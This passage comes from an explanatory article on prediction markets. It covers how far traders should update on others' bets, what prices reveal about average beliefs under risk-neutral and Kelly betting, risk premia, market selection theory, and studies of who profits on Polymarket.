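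Daniel and colleagues infer that one group of investors overreacts to news and stays biased for about five years, while another underreacts and catches up within about a year. In their model, the investors who underreact don't try to work out from the price what others know. This assumption comes from earlier work by Hong and Stein and is the opposite of what Milgrom and Stokey assume. The data fit the model, but Daniel and colleagues acknowledge that other biases could produce the same pattern.

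### How far should a trader move before betting?

If Alice learns that Bob wants to take the other side, she should probably move her estimate some way towards his before deciding whether to bet. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows" in a passage reproduced in Econlib's *Cowen and Hanson’s “Are Disagreements Honest?” summarizes the theoretical case against* (2015). But the opinion alone doesn't show how much the person knows.

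Suppose Alice has now tossed Aumann's coin four times and got three heads. Her probability for heads on the next toss is 2/3, the same as after a single head. Bob says his is 1/3, but she doesn't know how many tosses he has made. If he tossed the coin once and got tails, their combined evidence puts the chance of heads at 57%. If he got one head in four tosses, the chance is 50%, and if he got three heads in ten, it is 44%. So if Bob offers to sell her a contract on heads at 52 cents, she should accept in the first case and refuse in the other two, even though he tells her the same probability in all three.

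Aumann's theorem implies that Alice and the other trader would eventually agree if they kept exchanging revised probabilities, since each revision reveals a little more of the information behind it. Traders on an exchange usually can't do that. Alice sees a price and a quantity, and has to guess whether the other trader has done more research than she has, has read the same articles, or only wants insurance. She should revise her probability most if he seems to have good evidence that she lacks. If he has only read the same articles, his opinion adds less, though it might make her check her own reading of them. If he is buying insurance, she may have no reason to revise her probability at all.

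## What does the price say about what traders believe?

A contract's price settles at 60 cents when buyers want as many contracts at that price as sellers are willing to sell. People often read that price as a 60% chance, but to infer traders' beliefs from it, you have to assume something about how much each trader stakes.

### If everyone stakes everything

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), Manski assumed that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit. Such a trader spends her whole budget on "yes" if her belief is above the price and on "no" if it is below. Manski also assumed that budgets are unrelated to beliefs and that no trader is big enough to move the price.

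Take 100 traders with $100 each. If 60 of them buy "yes" at 60 cents, their $6,000 pays for 10,000 contracts. The other 40 have $4,000, which pays for 10,000 "no" contracts at 40 cents, so the two sides match. If the traders split 50–50, the buyers could afford only 8,333 contracts and the sellers 12,500, and the price would have to fall. In general, if a share s of the traders have beliefs above the price q, the two sides match when

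s/q = (1 − s)/(1 − q),

which gives s = q. At 60 cents, then, 60% of the traders think the event is more than 60% likely.

The price doesn't show how far each trader's belief is from 60%. The average belief is lowest, at 0.6 × 60% = 36%, if the 60 buyers are barely above 60% and the 40 sellers are sure the event won't happen. It is highest, at 60% + 0.4 × 60% = 84%, if the buyers are sure it will happen and the sellers are barely below 60%. For a price of q dollars, the average lies between q² and 2q − q². This range is widest at 50 cents, from 25% to 75%, and narrows as the price nears zero or a dollar. At 95 cents, it is about 90% to just under 100%.

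Manski's example was a contract that paid if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by June 2003. It traded at 75 cents in early October 2002, and on these assumptions the traders' average belief could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%. It wouldn't help if the traders learned from the price and moved their beliefs part of the way towards it, because no trader's belief would cross the price and they would all make the same trades as before.

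### If traders bet to make their money grow

Staking everything is a bad way to bet repeatedly, because a single loss leaves the trader with nothing. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out how much a gambler with useful but imperfect information should stake instead. Kelly betting means staking the fraction of one's wealth that maximises its expected growth rate.

A trader with wealth w who buys x contracts ends up with w + x(1 − q) if the event happens and w − xq if it doesn't. With a belief of p, a Kelly bettor chooses x to maximise

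p ln(w + x(1 − q)) + (1 − p) ln(w − xq).

The logarithm is there because growth compounds. It makes halving one's money exactly as bad as doubling it is good, and losing everything infinitely bad. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = w(p − q) / (q(1 − q)),

where a negative x means selling. A buyer pays q per contract and so stakes the fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of her wealth. A seller puts up 1 − q per contract and stakes (q − p)/q.

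When the price is 60 cents, a trader who puts the probability at 61% stakes 2.5% of her wealth, and one who puts it at 95% stakes 87.5%.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show what price results if everyone bets this way. Purchases must equal sales, so the x's of all the traders add up to zero. The term q(1 − q) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves Σw(p − q) = 0, or

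q = Σwp / Σw.

The price is the wealth-weighted average belief, in which each trader's probability counts in proportion to the trader's money.

Ana and Ben are Kelly bettors with $1,000 each. Ana gives an event a 70% chance and Ben gives it 50%, so the price is 60 cents. Ana stakes 0.1/0.4 of her money, or $250, which buys about 417 "yes" contracts. Ben stakes 0.1/0.6 of his, or $167, which buys about 417 "no" contracts at 40 cents. At 65 cents the trade wouldn't balance, because Ana would want only 220 contracts and Ben would want to sell her 659.

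If Ana had $3,000, the price would be 65 cents, although neither of them would have changed their mind about anything. (Settlement will shift money from one to the other, and with it some influence over the next price.)

The price depends on how traders decide how much to stake, as well as on how much money they have. If Ana and Ben each staked the full $1,000, as Manski's traders do, the price would be 50 cents, because equal sums buy equal numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts only at that price. It would stay at 50 cents even if Ana became 99% sure, whereas with Kelly betting it would rise to 74.5 cents.

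### How far is the price from the average belief?

Real traders probably fall between these models, or outside both. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to Manski in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* by calculating the price for many levels of risk aversion. They measured risk aversion with the same γ as in Merton's model of how much to invest in stocks, which is 0 for Manski's traders and 1 for Kelly bettors.

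When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within about one point of the average belief, but the gap was larger with risk-neutral traders. Gjerstad (2004) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*. With γ between 0.68 and 0.97, a range taken from an earlier empirical estimate, the price came within 0.8 cents of the average in a set of examples where most beliefs lay near the middle of their range.

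When γ is below 1, the price usually lies between the average belief and 50 cents. At 20 cents, $100 buys 500 "yes" contracts but only 125 "no" contracts. If people stake most of their money, a few buyers of "yes" can therefore match many buyers of "no" and keep the price above the average belief. When γ is above 1, traders respond weakly to small gaps between their beliefs and the price, so people with extreme beliefs have more influence and push the price towards zero or $1.

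According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the gap widens in these conditions:

- The price is close to zero or $1.
- Traders' beliefs are far apart, especially if they form two opposed camps.
- Something limits how much people can trade.
- Traders are unusually willing to take risks.

Manski's bounds combine the last of these with the most divided beliefs possible, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz call his model a worst case.

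Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked for evidence on how divided people really are. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people in polls thought he was the likelier winner. They tried various shapes for the distribution of beliefs and various levels of risk aversion, and the average belief consistent with both numbers was always between 54% and 59%. This is a fairly easy test, though, because the models agree most when prices are near 50 cents.

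The larger dataset came from Probability Football, a free online contest in which players gave a probability for every game of the American football season. It contained 1.4 million answers, about 1,320 per game. The price on a real-money exchange was generally close to the players' average, and where the two differed, the price was further from 50 cents, which fits a γ of about 5. But the contest players weren't the people trading on the exchange, so part of the gap could come from differences between the two groups.

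Manski (2005) accepted in a postscript to the final version of his paper that the price equals the budget-weighted average belief if everyone has logarithmic utility, which is what Kelly bettors maximise. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) later proved that logarithmic utility is the only risk-averse utility function for which the price and the average belief always match. So in a real market, an exact match would be a coincidence, but a close one would not be surprising.

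A price can be a good forecast without equaling traders' average belief. Some defenders of prediction markets therefore dismissed the dispute, and Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring". But whether prices match outcomes is a different question from what traders believe.

Laboratory experiments can test the link between prices and beliefs more directly, because the experimenter controls what each trader knows. *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (Mantovani and Filippin, 2026) reports such a test with 440 people. In each round a computer picked one of four urns, containing 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100, and a contract paid 100 if most of the marbles were blue. The 11 traders in each market got different clues about the number of blue marbles, each within five of the true number, so some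 knew the answer and others learned nothing useful. For the urn with 53 blue marbles, traders who read their clues correctly would put the chance that most were blue at 71% on average. Kelly bettors would bring the price to 71, and Manski's risk-neutral traders would bring it to only 55.

In half the markets, people traded continuously and could see each other's offers, much as on Kalshi or Polymarket. Prices moved towards the average belief during each round and ended close to it. In the other half, people submitted their orders without seeing anyone else's and all traded at a single price, which stayed closer to 50. That result looks like Manski's model, except that these traders staked only about half their money and staked more the more they disagreed with the price.

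Mantovani and Filippin also sorted people into markets by how much they disliked risk. In theory, this should have moved prices by up to 15 points, but it had no clear effect. So although prices under continuous trading were close to the average belief, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz would expect, the theory's explanation for this may be wrong.

### Staking less than the Kelly formula

Many gamblers who use the Kelly formula stake only a fixed fraction of what it recommends, usually because the full amount makes their wealth swing too much. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this fractional Kelly betting has another interpretation. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount with the belief

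p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q,

which lies part of the way from the trader's own belief to the price. If Ana halves her stake at 60 cents, she puts up $125, exactly as she would if she bet the full amount with a belief of 65%.

A trader can use this to allow for the possibility that other people know something she doesn't. Suppose Ana's 70% rests on 20 observations and she thinks the price reflects about 60 observations. She should then set λ to 20/80 and bet as if her belief were 62.5%. If she thought the price already contained everything she knew, λ would be zero and she wouldn't bet, which is also the conclusion of the no-trade theorem.

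In a market of fractional Kelly bettors, each person's weight in the price is λ times their wealth. If Ana halves her stake and Ben doesn't, the price falls from 60 cents to about 57. The weights reflect traders' confidence, whether or not it is justified, so a trader with poor judgement and no doubts gets more weight than an equally rich trader who recognises the limits of her knowledge.

Moving towards the price can also make a belief less accurate. In Mantovani and Filippin's experiment, some traders had clues proving that most of the marbles were not blue. They gave "mostly blue" a 4% chance on average before continuous trading, but because of the price, they raised this to 13% afterwards.

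### Charges for risk and for waiting

The models so far assume that traders have nothing at stake in the event except their bets. This simplification is reasonable for a football game but poor for the stock market, because many people who own shares also risk losing their jobs or businesses when the market falls.

Suppose everyone agrees a share will be worth $140 in a year if the economy does well and $80 if there is a recession, and that the two are equally likely. The average is $110. If safe investments pay 4%, someone who cared only about the average would pay $105.77 today. But the share does badly when its owners most need money, so they may be willing to pay only $100. At that price they expect to earn 10% instead of 4%, and the extra 6 percentage points are the risk premium.

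Someone who forgot about the premium would conclude from the price that traders see a 60% chance of a recession, when everyone in the example puts the chance at 50%. At the safe rate, $100 grows to $104, and the average of $140 and $80, weighted by their probabilities, is $104 only if the chance of a recession is 60%. Economists call this 60% a risk-neutral probability because it would explain the price if nobody minded risk.

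*Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities used for forecasting from the risk-neutral probabilities used to price options and similar contracts. The probabilities that analysts extract from option prices are risk-neutral. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (2026), which compares bitcoin contracts on Polymarket with options traded on Binance, therefore treats the option figures as a benchmark for prices, not as the actual chances.

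Binary contracts can contain the same charge. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, write the price as

q = p/R + Cov(m, payoff).

R is what a dollar grows to in a safe investment, and m measures how much traders value an extra dollar in each possible situation. The second term is positive if the contract pays when money is scarce. In the example above, a contract that pays $1 in a recession would cost about 58 cents. Of that, 48 cents is the value of a 50% chance of $1, discounted for a year's interest, and 10 cents is the added value of being paid at a bad time.

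The charge is tiny for many contracts. Gómez-Cram and colleagues study bets on whether a company's earnings will beat analysts' forecasts. These bets usually settle within ten days. The result depends mostly on one company, so investors can spread the risk by holding many other investments. Even someone who demanded a return of 20% a year would pay 59.7 cents for a contract with a 60% chance of paying out $1.

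Over longer periods, the wait for payment can by itself distort the price. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) describes a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, traders could buy "no" for about 96 cents. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming, but it is possible even if nobody involved expects the event, because a dollar certain to arrive in a year is worth only about 96 cents today if money can earn 4% elsewhere.

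*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) adds that fees, spreads and out-of-date offers can also make a price differ from a belief. A price is safest to read as an average belief when the contract settles soon, trading is heavy, the price is somewhere in the middle of its range, and the event doesn't affect most people's finances.

### What the price leaves out

Very different groups of traders can produce the same price, even when the price equals their average belief. In each row of the table, the price is 60 cents.

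| Buyers | Sellers | Share of the Kelly stake they bet | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with $1,000, belief 61% | One with $1,000, belief 59% | All of it | 42 |
| Ana, with $1,000, belief 70% | Ben, with $1,000, belief 50% | All of it | 417 |
| One with $1,000, belief 70% | Ten with $100 each, belief 50% | All of it | 417 |
| One with $1,000, belief 90% | One with $1,000, belief 30% | A third | 417 |

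The first two rows differ in how far apart the traders are. The number of contracts is some evidence of this, since people who disagree more trade more. But the last row has the same price and number of contracts as Ana and Ben's trade, even though its traders disagree three times as much. They hold more extreme views but trust them less, so an onlooker can't tell their trade from Ana and Ben's.

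The third row has ten people selling to one buyer. In Manski's model, the price does give the number of people on each side, but only because budgets in it are unrelated to beliefs. If budgets and beliefs are related, the price gives the number of dollars on each side.

People and dollars can point in opposite directions. In their Kalshi data on the 2024 election, Crane and Strumpf found that traders with more than 5,000 trades made 79% of the volume and placed 64% of their volume in the main contract on Trump. People who traded only once placed 73% of theirs on Harris. The price favoured Trump, so it would have been a bad guide to what those one-time customers were betting on. (Volume isn't the same as wealth, because an active trader can use the same dollars many times.)

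Surveys may show how opinions are distributed better than prices do. Manski recommends them for this reason, and adds that researchers can pay respondents according to the accuracy of their answers. Probability Football did something similar by awarding points under a rule that gave players the highest expected score when they reported the probabilities they believed. For teams that the market priced between 30 and 35 cents, the players' answers formed roughly a bell curve, with additional clusters at zero and 100% even after Wolfers and Zitzewitz removed the players who gave those two answers most often.

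## Does the trader with the worse belief lose in the long run?

Ana and Ben, the two Kelly bettors with $1,000 each, trade about 417 contracts at 60 cents because she gives the event a 70% chance and he gives it 50%. If the event happens, Ana ends up with $1,167 and Ben with $833. If they then bet on a second event of the same kind and neither has changed their mind, the price is 61.7 cents because Ana has more of the money. If the first event doesn't happen, Ana has $750, Ben has $1,250, and the next price is 57.5 cents.

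Market selection is the idea that money, and with it influence on prices, moves from less accurate traders to more accurate ones. This happens slowly in a market as simple as Ana and Ben's, and it doesn't always happen in more realistic markets.

### Wealth moves like probability

Suppose an onlooker thinks Ana and Ben are equally likely to be right. After a "yes", the onlooker applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of a "yes" under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that the two add up to 100%. Ana's hypothesis rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.7/0.6, or 58.3%, and Ben's falls to 41.7%. These are also their shares of the $2,000. After a "no", the probabilities would be 37.5% for Ana's hypothesis and 62.5% for Ben's, again the same as their shares of the money.

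Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a Kelly bettor with wealth w and belief p ends a round with wp/q if the event happens and w(1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. Since the price q is the wealth-weighted average belief, this is exactly Bayes' rule with wealth in place of probability, for any number of bettors. The price therefore changes like the forecast of someone gradually learning which trader to trust. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) likewise describes the market as a Bayesian learner.

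Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and random beliefs that never changed. After 15 rounds, 10 of which came out "yes", traders who believed in a probability of about two thirds had the most money. The distribution of wealth matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who started by thinking every probability equally likely and then saw the same 15 results.

They also prove a limit on how far the market can fall behind its best trader. They measure accuracy by log loss, a penalty of ln(1/p), where p is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Let L be the market's total penalty over many bets and Lᵢ the total for a trader who starts with a share wᵢ of the money. That trader's share is later wᵢe^(L − Lᵢ). Nobody can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and taking logarithms gives

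L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

For Ana and Ben, the last term is ln 2, or 0.69, the penalty for a single forecast of 50%. The market's total penalty will never exceed the better trader's by more than this, however many bets they make. With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is 4.6. The proof doesn't assume anything about how events come about, so the limit would hold even if an opponent chose the outcomes to increase the market's penalty. But the limit is relative to the best trader in the market, who may still forecast poorly.

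If people can trade several times before settlement, the timing of their forecasts matters as well as their average accuracy. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, describes two people who forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter. One puts the home team's chances at 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%, and the other at 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%. If the home team wins, their average Brier scores (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) are identical. But if each starts with $50 and they place Kelly bets against each other, the second person loses $9.45. His forecasts lag the other person's, so he buys before the price falls and sells before it rises. He loses the same amount whichever team wins, because the two agree by the last quarter and their final trade closes out their bets.

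### How many bets does it take?

Each "yes" multiplies the ratio of Ana's wealth to Ben's by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each "no" multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The price cancels out. If the true probability is 70%, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.082

per bet. For Ana to have 20 times as much money as Ben, the logarithm has to reach ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 36 independent bets on average.

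The figure of 0.082 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Ben's belief from the truth. For a true probability π and a belief p, it is

D(π, p) = π ln(π/p) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − p)).

This is the average extra log loss per bet from using p instead of the true probability. It is zero if p is correct and infinite if p is zero but the event is possible, because a Kelly bettor who rules out an event stakes everything against it and loses everything the first time it happens. When neither trader is exactly right, the logarithm of their wealth ratio grows at a rate equal to the difference between their divergences. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) shows this for traders who keep investing in the same proportions.

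The table gives the average number of bets it takes for a trader who knows the true probability to become 20 times as rich as a rival who started with the same amount.

| True probability | Rival's belief | Divergence | Bets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.0823 | 36 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.0216 | 139 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.0051 | about 590 |
| 70% | 69% | 0.0002 | about 12,700 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.0039 | about 770 |

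The divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error makes selection take about four times as long. An error of one percentage point produces a much larger divergence when the event is rare. In the last row, that error means the rival thinks the event is half as likely as it is.

At one bet a week, 590 bets take more than 11 years. The bets also have to be independent, so 590 contracts that all depend on the same election would count for much less.

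These are averages, and luck can easily produce the opposite result. Even after 36 bets, there is about a 9% chance that Ben is richer than Ana. In the simulation with 100 traders, the true probability was 50%, so the traders who were richest after 15 rounds were the ones whose mistakes happened to match the early results.

Luck matters about as much when forecasters compete for scores instead of money. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares someone who knows that a series of events each have a 50% chance with someone whose forecasts are 10 points off. The worse forecaster still has about a 16% chance of the better Brier score over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his own department's tournament for the 2010 football World Cup, but by so little that he thinks he probably got lucky. (The runner-up had been copying the bookmakers' odds.)

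### When both traders are wrong

Suppose the true probability is 60%. The opening price of 60 cents is then right, although Ana's belief is 10 points too high and Ben's is 10 points too low. On average, six out of ten bets should come out "yes", and that result multiplies Ana's wealth relative to Ben's by 1.4⁶ × 0.6⁴, or 0.976, so she slowly falls behind. Her divergence from the truth is 0.0226 and his is 0.0201, because an error of the same size produces a larger divergence when the belief is further from 50%.

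In the long run Ben therefore ends up with almost all the wealth, and market selection moves the price from the correct 60 cents to 50. Blume and Easley conclude more generally that if no one has the right belief, the price ends up at the belief with the smallest divergence from the truth. This doesn't contradict the limit on the market's log loss, which only guarantees that the market does about as well as Ben.

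Ben's advantage is so small that he would need about 115,000 bets to have a 98% chance of being ahead. Before then, whoever has been luckier will usually have most of the money. After 100 bets, there is already about a 75% chance that the price is below 55 cents or above 65 cents.

The price stays closer to the true probability if Ana and Ben stake only half the Kelly amount, which is the same as moving their beliefs halfway to the price before betting. If Ana has nearly all the money, the price is close to 70 cents, and Ben bets as if his belief were 60%. That is the true probability, so he wins money back. If Ben has nearly all the money, Ana bets as if her belief were 60%, and she wins money back. Neither can keep nearly all the money for good, and the price tends to return towards 60 cents, though it wanders by several cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* has a similar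 result, in which traders learn naively from prices and the price becomes more accurate than the most accurate trader.

### When traders learn from results

So far Ana and Ben have never changed their minds. Now suppose the true probability is 70%, Ana knows this, and Ben starts out thinking every probability is equally likely and updates after each result. His estimate soon gets close to 70%, but his small errors along the way add up. After 1,000 bets, Ana would typically have about 17 times as much money as he does, and after a million, about 530 times as much. His share of their combined wealth approaches zero even though his belief converges to the truth.

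Ben does much better if he considers only a short list of possibilities that includes the right one. If he starts out thinking that 70% and 50% are equally likely and rules out everything else, he will never have less than half as much money as Ana. (His forecasts are then the same as the prices in the original market between Ana and Ben, so the limit on the market's log loss applies to him too.)

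But a short list is risky, because if Ben considers only 65% and 50%, he becomes sure of 65% and stops learning. Easley and colleagues prove that if 65% is even slightly wrong, a trader like this eventually loses everything to a competitor who keeps estimating the probability from the data. The smaller the error, the longer this takes, so Ben could be the richer of the two for a long time first.

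### The market selection hypothesis

Economists first used the selection argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces it to Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953. Friedman thought natural selection among firms made the assumption more believable. Alchian was more careful, noting that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. He wrote that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Ben wins in this way when he and Ana are both wrong. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the argument to investors, arguing that better forecasters of stock prices would accumulate wealth and bring prices closer to true values.

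De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann challenged it with models of noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs. In the first, *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1989), these beliefs change unpredictably, which makes the price risky and discourages better-informed investors from betting heavily against them. Noise traders can then earn higher returns on average because they take on more risk. Blume and Easley reply that high average returns don't guarantee survival. (Staking everything on every favourable bet is the extreme case.)

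*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991) presents a second model, in which noise traders misjudge how much returns vary and can end up with most of the wealth. Merton's formula for how much to invest in stocks shows how underestimating the variance can make wealth grow faster. In the earlier example, where stocks return 6 percentage points a year more than a safe investment, an investor with a risk aversion of 4 puts 37.5% of her money in them. An equally cautious investor who thinks the variance is half as large puts in 75%. The second investor's wealth grows by about 3.4 percentage points a year more than the safe return, while the first investor's grows by only 2.0 points more. The first investor has made no mistake, because she is willing to give up growth for safety, but she gradually becomes a smaller part of the market.

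But the noise traders in this second model don't affect prices. Blume and Easley object that the two groups aren't really trading with each other. If noise traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and other traders could profit from those mistakes.

In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni studied a market in which prices respond to traders and people choose how much to save. He found that only traders with correct beliefs survive if two conditions hold:

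- Markets are complete, so people can bet on every possible outcome.
- Everyone is equally patient.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide range of economies whose total output stays within fixed limits. In these economies, how cautious people are doesn't affect whether they survive.

Suppose Ana is sure that "yes" will come up 70% of the time in the long run, and Ben is sure that it will come up 50% of the time. Ben thinks a future with 70% is impossible, so he will trade everything he would own in that future for what Ana would own in a future with 50%. If 70% turns out to be right, Ben has traded away everything he would have owned. Caution affects only how fast he loses his money.

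In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) then asked how far the result extends. They keep markets complete and give all traders the same preferences, so only their beliefs differ. Selection works if either total output or relative risk aversion stays within limits. Relative risk aversion is the γ in Merton's formula, and it can change as people get richer. If both grow without limit, selection can fail. The more accurate trader may become so cautious as she gets richer that the less accurate one keeps up, and in one of their examples the two end up consuming equal shares. Kogan and colleagues also construct an economy in which a mistaken trader's share shrinks toward zero but still fluctuates enough that the trader keeps affecting prices.

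Most of this work compared traders in pairs, which can be misleading. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, found a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, proposed a different test for equally patient traders in complete markets with limited output. Under this test, a trader disappears if and only if he is less accurate than a Bayesian who starts by giving some weight to every trader's belief.

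For example, if the true probability were about 60.3%, Ana and Ben would be equally inaccurate and would forever take turns being richer. A third trader who always copied the richer one would lose everything, because each time the lead changed, he would switch only after the new leader had made money at his expense.

### How mistaken traders survive

The simplest way for Ben to survive is to spend less. In *The Market Organism*, traders have the same kind of preferences as Kelly bettors but spend part of their wealth each period and reinvest a fraction β. The traders who survive have the highest value of

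ln β − D(π, p).

If the truth is 70%, Ana's divergence is zero and Ben's is 0.082. But if she spends 10% of her wealth between bets and he spends 2%, her score is −0.105 and his is higher, at −0.102, so in the end he has nearly all the money. When beliefs are closer together, a smaller difference in spending can cancel the advantage of the more accurate one. A trader who correctly believes 60% would lose her advantage over someone who believes 55% if she spent about half a percentage point more of her wealth between bets than he did.

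Mistaken beliefs can also survive if there is no way to bet against them. Suppose one of three candidates will win an election, but the only contract is on candidate A. Someone who is right about A's chances but swaps B's and C's will never lose money because of that mistake. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) shows that in an economy with such gaps, a trader's survival is always consistent with some beliefs that are far from the truth. It also shows that mistaken traders can survive and influence prices even if they are less patient than traders with correct beliefs.

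Blume and Easley describe another way incomplete markets can remove the more accurate traders. If optimists push up the price of an asset and others can't fully bet against them, people who see that the asset is overpriced have less reason to save. They sensibly spend more now, and their share of the wealth declines. Limits on borrowing can have a similar effect. Rieger (2018) found in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* that traders with inaccurate expectations survived in numerical simulations with a collateral requirement.

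With enough traders, some will do well by chance. *Market Selection in Large Economies* (Massari, 2014) compares a skilled group, who learn by Bayes' rule, with a huge crowd in which each person has a different fixed guess. If everyone is less cautious than a Kelly bettor, the crowd ends up with all the money. The members who get rich are those whose guesses happened to be closest to what occurred, and nobody could have identified them beforehand. Prices still become accurate, because the lucky guesses match the frequency of the event.

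Most of these models assume that the same people trade forever. On a real exchange, experienced traders leave and new ones arrive with untested beliefs. Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, add this turnover to a market in which wealth depends on past bets. Disagreement never ends, and a few people become very rich through bold bets that happened to succeed. Their beliefs then strongly influence the price, which no longer reveals the true probability. But in this model the true probability is the average of everyone's beliefs, so it suits outcomes that depend on investor confidence better than outcomes that beliefs can't affect, such as snowfall.

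## Do better forecasters make more money in practice?

The theory of market selection deals with traders whose beliefs and staking rules are known, but real trading records show only what people bought, when, and at what price. Polymarket's records are unusually complete because a public blockchain logs every trade, so researchers can work out each account's profit. Three large studies from 2026 did this and found that a small minority makes most of the money, but they reach different conclusions about what that minority is good at.

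### The right side at the wrong price

Suppose Alice and Bob both buy "yes" on an event, and it happens. Alice bought early at 50 cents and makes 50 cents. Bob waited until the price was 85 cents and makes 15. If the event hadn't happened, Alice would have lost 50 cents and Bob 85.

To make money, a trader who holds contracts to settlement has to be right more often than the price implies. One trader can therefore pick the winning side more often than another and still lose money. If Bob always pays 85 cents and is right 80% of the time, he loses 5 cents per contract on average (0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 85). If Alice always pays 50 cents and is right 55% of the time, she makes 5 cents.

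Joshua Della Vedova, a professor at the University of San Diego, found this pattern in 222 million trades. According to the abstract reproduced in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Small differences in price are enough to produce this result. A trader who is right 51.3% of the time loses 0.7 cents per contract at an average price of 52 cents, while one who is right 49.9% of the time makes 0.9 cents at an average price of 49 cents.

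The bots entered on average more than eight days before settlement, and casual retail traders about three. Quantpedia attributes roughly 70% of the bots' advantage to this timing and the rest to the spread and better-placed orders. Among human traders, accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the prices they got.

According to Silverman, Popper and Patino's *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Della Vedova classed an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made 1,000 trades in total. Some of these accounts probably belong to people who trade often. Pew Research Center found that 11% of Polymarket users made at least 1,000 trades in a six-week period, and that the typical user in this group lost around $140. Most of Della Vedova's bots lost money too. When Silverman and colleagues applied his definition to accounts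 active since the beginning of 2025, most of the bots' profit went to 823 accounts that had each made more than $100,000.

The pattern may also depend on how simple the contracts are. Della Vedova looked at 14.1 million stock option contracts too, and found that the more accurate options traders did make more money. Options traders choose a strike price and an expiry date as well as a direction, which gives them more ways to profit from a good forecast.

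### A few accounts take most of the profit

In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less* reports that the data cover 2.4 million users and that 69% of accounts lost money, so this top 1% is about 7,400 accounts. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes a more recent analysis of betting on the November 2026 midterms, which also found that more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money.

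Concentrated profits aren't evidence of skill by themselves, because some people stake far more than others. Suppose 1,000 people bet on a fair coin, where skill makes no difference. Ten of them stake $10,000 each and the other 990 stake $10 each. On average, half of each group wins, so 5 large winners make $50,000 in total and 495 small winners make $4,950. The large winners are 1% of all winners but take 91% of the profits.

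Akey and colleagues find that successful traders post limit orders, which tend to end up on the winning side, while unsuccessful traders use market orders. But posting limit orders doesn't guarantee success. The biggest losers also supply liquidity, according to Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), which is based on a discussion with three of the co-authors.

The cost of trading immediately explains only some of the losses. A personal blog's summary of the paper, which shares the paper's title, *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), says that about one in five losing accounts would have made a profit without that cost.

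*Polymarket Users* (2026) values open positions at current market prices in its main figures, so these profits include paper gains. They also include results from suspected wash trades, in which people trade with themselves to appear active. Neither seems likely to change the overall results much, but both could affect those of individual accounts.

### Separating skill from luck

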